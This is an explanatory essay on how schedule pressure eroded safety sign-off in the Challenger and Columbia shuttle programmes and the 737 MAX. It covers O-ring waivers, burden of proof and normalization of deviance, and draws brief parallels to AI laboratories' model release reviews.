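# How schedule pressure weakened safety sign-off in spaceflight and aviation, and what it implies for AI oversight

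## What a formal safety sign-off is and what a deadline can do to it

A safety sign-off is a formal, recorded decision by a named person or body that a system is safe enough to proceed. Space agencies require one before a launch, and aviation regulators require one before a new airliner carries passengers. Since about 2023, the largest AI laboratories have done something similar before they release a new model. The people who sign rely on evidence that others have prepared, usually with a target date already set, and rarely inspect the hardware or software themselves.

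Some of the most closely investigated accidents in aerospace involved vehicles that had been signed off in formal reviews. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, and the shuttle Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth in February 2003. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. The reviews of all four vehicles took place under schedule pressure, meaning any deadline, rival or production target that gives the people who run or decide a review a reason to avoid delay. This does not prove that the pressure caused the accidents, since many reviews are held against a deadline and nothing goes wrong.

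### The parts of a sign-off

A working sign-off has five parts:

- A requirement, which engineers write down before they know the results. The shuttle's designers expected neither that insulating foam would break off and hit the vehicle nor that the joints of its booster rockets would seal poorly. Either event therefore violated the specification, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the second shuttle loss.
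- Evidence that bears on the requirement, such as test results, calculations and the history of earlier flights.
- A reviewer who did not produce the evidence. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* put the principle as "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".
- An authority able to stop the work. NASA's *NPR 7120.5*, the agency's rulebook for managing space projects, separates approval (a required official authorises the project to proceed) from concurrence (an official agrees that the plan is acceptable). Someone whose role ends at agreeing or disagreeing does not thereby have the power to halt anything.
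- A record of who decided what, and on what grounds.

One part of a sign-off can fail while the others appear to work. Before each shuttle launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that moved up through four levels of management and ended with everyone responsible signing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this chain of consensus in effect left no one accountable. Managers at the top depended on engineers at the bottom for the analysis, and each level shortened it before passing it up. NASA had a full record and many signatures, but nobody had looked at the problem afresh.

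### Burden of proof

The same evidence can justify opposite decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Either those who want to proceed must show that the system is safe, or those who object must show that it is unsafe.

In an invented example, a ferry needs a new relief valve, and the safety requirement is that it can stick no more than once in 1,000 openings. Engineers can test 100 openings a day and the ferry sails in three days, so they test 300. The valve never sticks.

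If the builder must show that the valve is safe, the ferry stays in port, because 300 openings without a fault are weak evidence. A valve that sticks once in 500 openings, twice the permitted rate, would pass the same test about 55% of the time. For 95% confidence that the valve meets the requirement, the engineers would need roughly 3,000 openings without a fault, which would take 30 days of testing.

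If the objector must prove the valve unsafe, the ferry sails, because there is no failure to cite as evidence. Even one failure would not have been enough, because a valve exactly at the permitted limit sticks at least once in 300 openings about 26% of the time. The objector would need two failures to meet the same 95% standard.

A shortage of time also has opposite effects under the two rules. Cutting testing from 30 days to three keeps the ferry in port when the builder carries the burden of proof, but helps it leave when the objector does, because fewer tests reveal fewer faults. If an organisation lets the burden shift from builder to objector, a tight deadline therefore makes approval more likely instead of less, even if the requirement and the test procedure stay the same.

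The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that before both shuttle losses, NASA managers asked worried engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. For Columbia, the demand was close to circular because analysts had to prove that a foam strike threatened the vehicle before they could get the photographs that would have settled the question.

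### Waivers and technical authority

A builder who must show that a system meets every safety requirement may never launch anything, since complicated machines seldom meet them all. The usual solution is a *waiver*, which is written permission to proceed even though the system does not meet a stated safety requirement. NASA's software engineering handbook describes a waiver as an intentional, documented release from a requirement already in force, and says NASA does not grant waivers permanently.

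Waivers are a normal tool, and they accumulate. In 2003 the shuttle's critical items list had 4,222 entries in the most serious class, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board defined as failures that would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Of those entries, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An individual waiver may be sound, but with thousands on file, a manager can no longer tell from the existence of a waiver whether anyone has thought about the hazard recently.

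It matters a good deal who grants waivers. The office that ran the shuttle programme controlled its schedule, budget and technical requirements, as well as the waivers to those requirements, so the people who would suffer from a delay could avoid it by excusing the fault. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick.

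As a remedy, the Board recommended a *technical authority*, an engineering office funded and managed separately from the project. The office would be responsible for the requirements, and only it could grant waivers. It would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA adopted the idea in a slightly softer form. When a project asks for relief from a requirement under the technical authority's control, NASA treats the technical authority's ruling as binding, and the project manager can accept it, appeal or withdraw the request. On other decisions the technical authority can file a formal dissent but generally can't stop the work, because the manager may go ahead "at risk" while the dispute goes to higher officials.

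### Four responses to a shortage of review time

Suppose the ferry company accepts that it needs 30 days of testing but has only a week. It can delay, cut the review, hand the review to the builder, or automate it. Organisations combine these options, but the options have different drawbacks, and outsiders can see some of them much more easily than others.

A delay costs money and damages reputation immediately and visibly. NASA still stopped flying, sometimes for months, over faults with an obvious link to losing a vehicle, such as wiring malfunctions. These stoppages used up slack that NASA might have needed for later problems. By February 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, delays over two mechanical faults had left no margin before a date a year away that management had set for launching a section of the International Space Station. Another delay, whatever its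 cause, was therefore going to do more damage than the last.

Cutting the review means running fewer tests, holding shorter meetings or asking a narrower question. During Columbia's final flight, engineers shortened their briefing on the foam strike to fit the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that the briefing still took 40 minutes and reached the senior mission managers as a three-minute item. The engineers' doubts about their own analysis were lost along the way. An outsider has almost no way to notice this kind of loss, because a shortened review leaves much the same paperwork as a full one, with a record of the meeting and the decision.

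In aviation, *delegated certification* means that a regulator authorises a manufacturer's own employees, called designees, to approve parts of a design on its behalf. A reasonable argument for this is that the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the regulator can't hire enough people to match them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe Boeing staff doing much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the US Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw.

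Such an arrangement erodes the overseer's own competence, and the loss can be slow to show. In 1996 NASA began moving shuttle operations to a single contractor and gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points. That November an outside safety panel judged that the streamlining had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team told NASA that its safety organisation was not independent enough and that the drive to cut costs was eroding its ability to manage risk. Outsiders can usually read the contract or regulation that hands over the work, but they can't easily tell how carefully a designee examined a particular part.

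Automated tools give quick answers, but those answers are reliable only within the range where somebody has checked the tool. To estimate the damage to Columbia, engineers used a computer model named Crater on debris about 400 times larger than the objects it was built for. The engineers who ran it were also working without guidance from more experienced colleagues in California for the first time on a mission. They noted the size mismatch at the bottom of a slide, but the manager who received the briefing still took the analysis for rigorous and quantitative work. Crater is an imperfect example of automated review because it assisted engineers and did not replace them, but automated review has the same hazard, since a tool's output looks equally authoritative inside and outside its valid range. Outsiders can judge an automated review only if somebody publishes that range.

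Of the four responses, only delay is reliably visible to customers, rivals and the press when the decision is made. A manager who delays faces consequences immediately and personally, while one who shortens a review faces them only if the system later fails, which it usually doesn't. This difference would favour the less visible responses even in an organisation where everybody cared about safety.

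### Knowing trade-offs and moving standards

The simplest explanation of a bad sign-off is that managers knew the danger and put money or the deadline first. Barkett and colleagues use the standard name for this view, the "amoral calculator" model. In this model, decision-makers weigh what they would gain by breaking a safety norm against what they might lose, and break it if they expect to come out ahead.

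The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the Challenger decision, told Times Higher Education that the actions she had at first taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Her alternative explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept a known departure from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The first time a shuttle came home with damage that the design did not allow for, engineers analysed it, concluded that the vehicle could tolerate it, and flew again. That decision set a precedent, so engineers treated similar damage on later flights as expected, and they widened the expected range when they saw somewhat worse damage.

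Nobody higher up intervened, even though the problems with the booster seals and the foam were common knowledge at NASA. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes this to *structural secrecy*, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who decide, without anyone hiding it. Senior reviewers knew that the damage occurred, but they lacked an independent view of how serious it was because their information came from the project groups that had already judged it acceptable.

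On this account, a deadline affects safety decisions mostly long before the final meeting. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to survive did not get enough time for a thorough hazard analysis. By launch day, a manager might never face a choice between safety and the date, because earlier reviews had classified the problem as routine maintenance.

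The Columbia inquiry applied the same explanation to both shuttle losses, but this isn't independent confirmation. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter. Better support comes from NASA's open discussion of both problems in review after review, since people who knowingly break a rule don't usually discuss it openly. The two explanations can also both be true. The same chapter describes an agency cutting corners on a very tight budget, and the Board insisted that individuals remained responsible for what they did.

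The choice between them matters mostly for the remedy. Penalties may deter a manager who knows the risk, but they do little to change the behavior of one who has followed every rule and believes the system is safe. For the same reason, Barkett and colleagues argue that adding rules is unlikely to be enough. They would give safety staff the authority to halt a release and would not let managers under pressure to ship overrule them.

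### Release reviews at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's counterpart to a flight review is the release review. The laboratory tests a trained model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and for troubling behaviour, such as deceiving its users. It then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The requirements are usually set out in a safety framework, the laboratory's published rules linking a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. The laboratory reports its tests and its reasons for release in a public document called a system card. The reviewer and the authority able to stop the work also mostly belong to the laboratory. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the self-certification behind the 737 MAX, though they concede that the analogy is imperfect because an engineer can inspect a rubber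 seal and measure its erosion, while with an AI model it is often unclear whether an odd result is a warning or just how the system normally behaves.

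## 1981 to 1986: the O-ring waivers and the decision to launch Challenger

Engineers could inspect the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after almost every flight, because ships recovered the spent boosters from the sea. They found heat damage after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and continued to find, measure and explain such damage until 28 January 1986, when hot gas burned through a booster joint on Challenger and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers and usually called the Rogers Commission, reported later that year. It found that NASA had followed its launch review procedure for this flight, but that the several inches of paperwork from the review contained no mention of the trouble with the seals.

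### The joint and its seals

Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Crews assembled each booster at the launch site by stacking four steel cases of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, known as a field joint, and a layer of putty kept the flame away from the rings. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the steel parts and seal it within a fraction of a second. The secondary O-ring was the backup.

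The designers expected the rising pressure to squeeze the steel parts together. A test in 1977 showed that they moved apart instead, opening the gap by as much as 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and his branch chief sent two memos asking for a correction. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and Marshall and Thiokol were still arguing about its size when Challenger flew.

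The size of the gap mattered because the secondary ring was a reliable backup only just after ignition. By Thiokol's figures, it would seal the joint if the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds, but was less likely to after that and unlikely to after 330 milliseconds. Anything that slowed the rings, such as cold, therefore pushed sealing closer to the time when the joint had no reliable backup.

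### How damage became acceptable

After the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a recovered field joint. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected gas to reach the O-rings. Yet nobody raised the damage at the top-level review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

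NASA then rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that its complete failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup (the R stood for redundancy). In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the pressure had passed about 40% of its maximum, and removed the R. A Criticality 1 joint violated the shuttle requirement that such systems survive a single failure, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying it. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983.

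The next shuttle flew seven days later, on 4 April. According to the Presidential Commission, interviews with two programme officials indicated that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said that people in the programme considered the boosters one of the least worrying parts of the shuttle. The timing suggests a connection, but the witnesses contradict each other.

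The new rating barely changed how managers thought about the joint. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme in 1983, testified that he had approved the waiver on the assumption that the secondary ring would usually work, and would fail only with an unfavourable combination of part dimensions. Documents at both Marshall and Thiokol still carried the old 1R rating long afterwards. Managers continued to cite the secondary ring to explain why damage to the primary ring was tolerable, although NASA had formally declared that it could not depend on the secondary ring.

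In February 1984 a flight came back with O-ring erosion in one field joint and in one nozzle joint, where the booster's nozzle attaches to the lowest case. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Based on that margin of about 5%, Marshall recorded that the damage was no obstacle to future launches, and headquarters approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, though nobody had redesigned the joint. The engineers now compared each new finding with their figure for acceptable damage instead of with the original expectation of no damage.

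In April 1984, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the seals. Thiokol sent back a plan for the review in May, but Thiokol and Marshall did not deliver the final answer until August 1985, and the shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

Meanwhile, the leak test for the seals was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew small holes in the putty, and each hole could focus a jet of burning gas on the ring behind it. As the pressure went up, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed in testimony that the leak test could cause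 the erosion he was worried about. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure every joint had passed the test.

### A cold flight and a launch constraint

In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch before Challenger's final flight. Hot gas got past the primary ring of a field joint for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the hardware, found the grease between the two rings "blackened just like coal". Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

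Mulloy's briefing to the next level at Marshall ran to 18 pages and mentioned temperature. The version that reached headquarters was a single chart that did not. It gave "limited exposure and redundancy" as the reasons for accepting the risk, more than two years after NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant.

Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. The joint had to seal in well under a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

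In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, Boisjoly describes a primary ring that had eroded by 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed during the two minutes of firing. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it held. The primary ring's erosion was almost twice the maximum Thiokol had calculated. Mulloy explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, which this one had not.

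In response, Mulloy and a committee at Marshall imposed a *launch constraint* in July 1985. Under Marshall's rules, an open problem with a critical part blocked every launch until someone fixed it or showed good reason to think it would not recur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint required him to present the latest data at each review and show that they were within past experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, understood a constraint to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, though he said he had not known of this one.

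The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but a field joint failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the inquiry, asked Mulloy why he had not restricted the field joint as well, since a failed prediction for one joint should cast doubt on the prediction for the other. He replied that he had not really thought about it, and suggested that the primary ring in a field joint had always sealed in the end. Mulloy both imposed the constraint and waived it, and he needed no agreement from anyone outside his project. NASA's rules required the booster project to report launch constraints to the next level up, but officials there never learned of this one.

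On 19 August 1985, however, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters officials on every known case of erosion. They recommended speeding up work to eliminate the damage but advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. The Presidential Commission concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

Staff inside Thiokol expressed more alarm. On 31 July Boisjoly warned the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in a field joint could end in "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, one of their managers, opened a report in October with the word "HELP!" and wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work.

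In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed. Russell drafted a request to close the seal problem while the task force was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request, but staff at Marshall still marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this an error. Because the problem was listed as closed, the quality officer had no reason to give the reviewers the usual reminder of an open constraint.

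### A review without the seals

The launch review for Challenger moved up through four levels:

- At Level IV, the contractors certified their own hardware in writing. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, signed on 9 January.
- At Level III, NASA's project managers examined those certificates. Mulloy and Kilminster signed the endorsement for the boosters on 15 January.
- At Level II, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, received a certificate for every part of the vehicle.
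- At Level I, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, chaired the final conference on 15 January.

All of this happened on schedule and in the prescribed order. On 23 January Moore declared the shuttle ready to fly, pending a few open items. Neither he nor Aldrich knew of the launch constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers.

Aldrich later searched the old files to see how he could have missed the problem. He found that Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Project managers had to log anomalies and send them to his office, but they had come to expect erosion, so it never entered the system designed to warn him. Normalization of deviance had therefore changed what managers reported as well as how engineers judged the damage, and this led to structural secrecy. The Presidential Commission interpreted the testimony to mean that managers at Thiokol and Marshall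 did not believe the erosion was critical.

### Twenty-four flights a year

One early plan called for a shuttle launch every week. In 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and the Presidential Commission found that even this "modest" rate had strained the programme. NASA planned 15 flights for 1986, and its two training simulators could support at most 12 to 15 a year. Some contract employees at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took parts from other shuttles to supply 45 of the roughly 300 that Challenger needed.

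The pace of flights also kept evidence out of Challenger's formal review. The previous shuttle was still in orbit when the final conference met on 15 January. It had launched with its joints at 58°F, and inspectors later found erosion in one field joint and problems in both nozzle joints of its recovered boosters. They finished on 19 January, too late for the formal review, though Marshall's managers could have used the result at their last meeting before launch. NASA did not require inspectors to finish with one flight before managers approved the next.

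NASA had planned to launch Challenger on 22 January, postponed the launch three times, and called off an attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds. Challenger was due to fly again in May, when NASA also intended to send two spacecraft towards Jupiter. If NASA missed that window, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again.

Those Jupiter missions are the report's clearest link between a deadline and a relaxed safety requirement, although their hardware played no part in Challenger's loss. They needed a new upper stage, the Centaur, which would carry highly volatile fuel inside the shuttle's cargo bay. NASA had granted several safety waivers for it, and others were pending. Engineers had worked out safety improvements for a later military version, but NASA left them off the first two Centaurs because of the rush. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75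 million to add them.

### The evening of 27 January

After the scrubbed attempt, managers aimed for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. At a 2 p.m. meeting, managers discussed what the cold might do to water pipes and fire equipment on the launch pad, but nobody mentioned the seals. The managers asked everybody to call in with any concerns.

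Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast about half an hour later and were alarmed. At 5:45 p.m. they told Marshall managers by telephone that NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, later said he had taken this as a recommendation to delay and thought Aldrich should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, said he had heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

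A longer teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., linking Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings and thicken the grease around them, so they would take longer to seal. He compared cold rubber to a brick pushed into a crack and warm rubber to a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. Kilminster supported it.

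The NASA managers disputed Thiokol's reasoning. Gas had leaked past the seals on an October 1985 flight at 75°F, so they questioned whether cold was to blame. Test data presented that evening showed the O-rings working at 30°F, though the tests used a scaled device and not a real booster joint. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. By his own account, he may have added that such a rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

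Mulloy had a point that 53°F was only the limit of experience. Nobody had measured a temperature at which the seals would fail. But this was a reason for confidence only if the objectors had to prove that the joint was unsafe. If Thiokol and NASA had to show that it was safe at 30°F, the lack of data was enough reason not to launch.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and Thiokol muted its line at about 10:30 p.m. The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and gave up when he saw he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but they did not persuade the managers either. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the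 four managers made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not.

In Florida, Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, spent the same half hour arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He understood that the booster had been approved only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. He could see why NASA might question a limit of 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even in extreme cold. The managers satisfied the written requirement by applying it only to the fuel.

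At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

Lund, who changed his position, gave the fullest explanation of the reversal. He told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he had not noticed the change until days later. Boisjoly described the meeting similarly. Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts and said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The witnesses gave these accounts from memory, after they knew how the flight had ended. But Lund and Boisjoly agree about the burden of proof, even though Lund was one of the four managers who decided to recommend the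 launch, while Boisjoly opposed it and had no say in the final decision.

### Who heard, and who did not

At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy called Aldrich. They told him that rough seas had driven off the booster recovery ships and that NASA might lose some parachutes and other equipment, but they did not mention the two-hour argument over the seals. NASA's launch rules included an advisory limit for weather in the recovery area, so they had to discuss the weather with him. The rules had no limit for joint temperature, so Mulloy regarded the dispute over the seals as a Level III matter that Level III had resolved.

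Early the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas was outside the chain of launch decisions and did not pass this on. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the launch site testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. The launch director said in February, after the accident, that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' limit. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the team that managed the countdown.

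The same gap in the rules kept a second warning from being reported. Between 7 and 9 a.m., an inspection crew measured the boosters with an infrared thermometer and found surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The crew did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature. The joint that failed was the lowest field joint on the right booster.

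Top managers did hear about the ice on the launch pad. At 9 a.m. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, said it could not assure them that it was safe to fly, because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines lit. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle, and Aldrich decided to proceed. The Presidential Commission judged Rockwell's wording ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for seeming to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The managers with authority to stop the launch heard this doubt directly and went ahead, so better communication would not necessarily have saved Challenger.

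### What 24 successful flights proved

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights sounds stronger than it is. Suppose that each flight has the same chance *p* of losing the vehicle, independent of the others. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

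A shuttle that was lost on about one flight in nine would still have had a 5% chance of matching NASA's record of 24 flights without a loss. To show with 95% confidence that the loss rate was below one in 100, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss, which would have taken more than 12 years at the planned 24 flights a year. Both calculations assume that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but Challenger launched with its booster joints at about 31°F, and no earlier flight had launched with joints below 53°F.

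The damage to the rings carried far more information than the absence of a crash, but the managers looked at only part of it. That evening they compared the temperatures of the flights on which field-joint rings had shown damage. There were seven, spread from 53°F to 75°F, with damage to several rings at both ends, and they saw no pattern. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo statistics handout, sets this plot beside one that includes the flights without damage. In the second plot the undamaged flights all sit on the warm side. According to the Presidential Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. (One of the 20 is a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

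A short calculation would have shown how unlikely it was for the four coldest flights all to have damage by chance. Seven of the 23 inspected flights had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among those seven is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. The higher leak-check pressure is another possible explanation, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. But only six of the 15 flights at that pressure had damage, and the chance that these would include all four cold ones is still only about 1.1%.

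The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some measured quantity. For each of the six primary rings in a flight's field joints, they fitted

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

where *p* is the chance of heat damage and *T* the temperature of the joint in degrees Fahrenheit. At 75°F the equation gives a chance of about 3% per ring, at 53°F about 26%, and at 31°F about 82%, which would mean damage to roughly five rings out of six.

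The same model fitted only to the seven damaged flights gives about 21% at 31°F and about 22% at 75°F. The apparent effect of temperature disappears because this fit leaves out the undamaged flights, which show that warm flights usually returned without O-ring damage. Cherry wonders whether the managers would have seen the trend even in the incomplete plot if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

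A joint may hold even if its O-ring is damaged, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure in a field joint. Their estimate was at least 13% for a launch at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. These figures need some caution because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest launch in the data, and the three already knew which part had failed. Their analysis shows that data NASA already had indicated much greater danger in the cold, though it doesn't show that Challenger was certain to be lost. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out such an analysis.

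### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, wrote his own appendix to its report, Appendix F, on the shuttle's reliability. He asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. If management's figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

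The flight record before Challenger could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is about 79% if the risk per flight is one in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it is one in 100,000, as management estimated. Managers could therefore believe for five years that the risk was a thousand times lower than their engineers thought without seeing a result that contradicted them. The loss on the 25th flight favored the engineers' estimate, which gives a chance of about 22% of a loss within 25 flights, compared with about one in 4,000 under management's.

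NASA distrusted this kind of reasoning, which was part of the trouble. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." Yet on the night of 27 January, NASA's managers pressed Boisjoly to quantify the risk of launching before they would stop, although the agency had not estimated that risk itself.

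### The Rogers Commission and Vaughan

The Rogers Commission put most of the blame on managers and poor communication. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's case that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. The commission also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

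Diane Vaughan disputed much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which drew on NASA's archived documents, the inquiry's interviews and her own. She argued that inside NASA the words "waiver" and "constraint" referred to routine steps that required engineers to review a problem and justify another flight, though they suggested to outsiders that somebody had overridden a safety barrier. Feynman had compared the repeated acceptance of damage to Russian roulette, in which every survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer. Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance differs in that the people involved don't know they are gambling.

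Testimony from the launch's strongest opponents supports her. Boisjoly told the inquiry that one of his charts that night gave Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly, and that he had been comfortable with those reasons within the range of past experience. McDonald, who argued against the launch until nearly midnight, had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the problem. Both men had largely accepted their managers' reasoning until the cold arrived, though hindsight makes them look like lone dissenters from the start.

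Her account fits the summer of 1985 less well. Boisjoly, who warned about loss of life, and Ebeling, who called for help, did not regard the damage as normal. By the end of the year, Ebeling was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until the joint was fixed, though he admitted that he had not said so "to the right people". At least some engineers no longer believed the risk was acceptable, while the official record still described it that way.

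The Rogers Commission had ample evidence of schedule pressure on the shuttle programme but little evidence that it affected the decision on the night before the launch. The overtime, missing parts and overlapping flights are well documented. Everyone with a key role in the decision swore that nobody outside NASA had pressed for a launch, and investigators found no sign of the rumoured broadcast from orbit during the president's State of the Union address. These findings concern outside pressure and are little help in judging the effect of the production target that NASA had set for itself. The evidence of pressure at the teleconference consists of Mulloy's remark about April, Boisjoly's impression that his managers were under great pressure, and Thiokol's dependence on its customer. No document or witness shows a manager accepting a danger he recognised in order to keep the date, and the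 same managers had called off a launch that day because of crosswinds.

Vaughan's view that schedule pressure had shaped the decision long before the final meeting is harder to test, because people rarely mention that kind of pressure when they explain their motives. It does affect how they spend their time, though, and the record of that supports her view. Headquarters waited 16 months for a full answer about the seals, only eight to ten engineers were working in earnest on the most dangerous joint in the vehicle, and nobody had compared the condition of the seals after 23 flights with the launch temperatures. NASA's handling of crosswinds also fits her account, since it had a written limit for wind but no written limit on how cold the joint could be.

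## 1986 to 2003: NASA's reforms and the loss of Columbia

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joints, moved control of the programme from Houston to its Washington headquarters, and set up a safety office there. Flights resumed in September 1988, and the shuttle completed 87 missions before Columbia's last. That was about six a year, compared with the 24 NASA had once planned. The redesigned joints played no part in the loss of Columbia.

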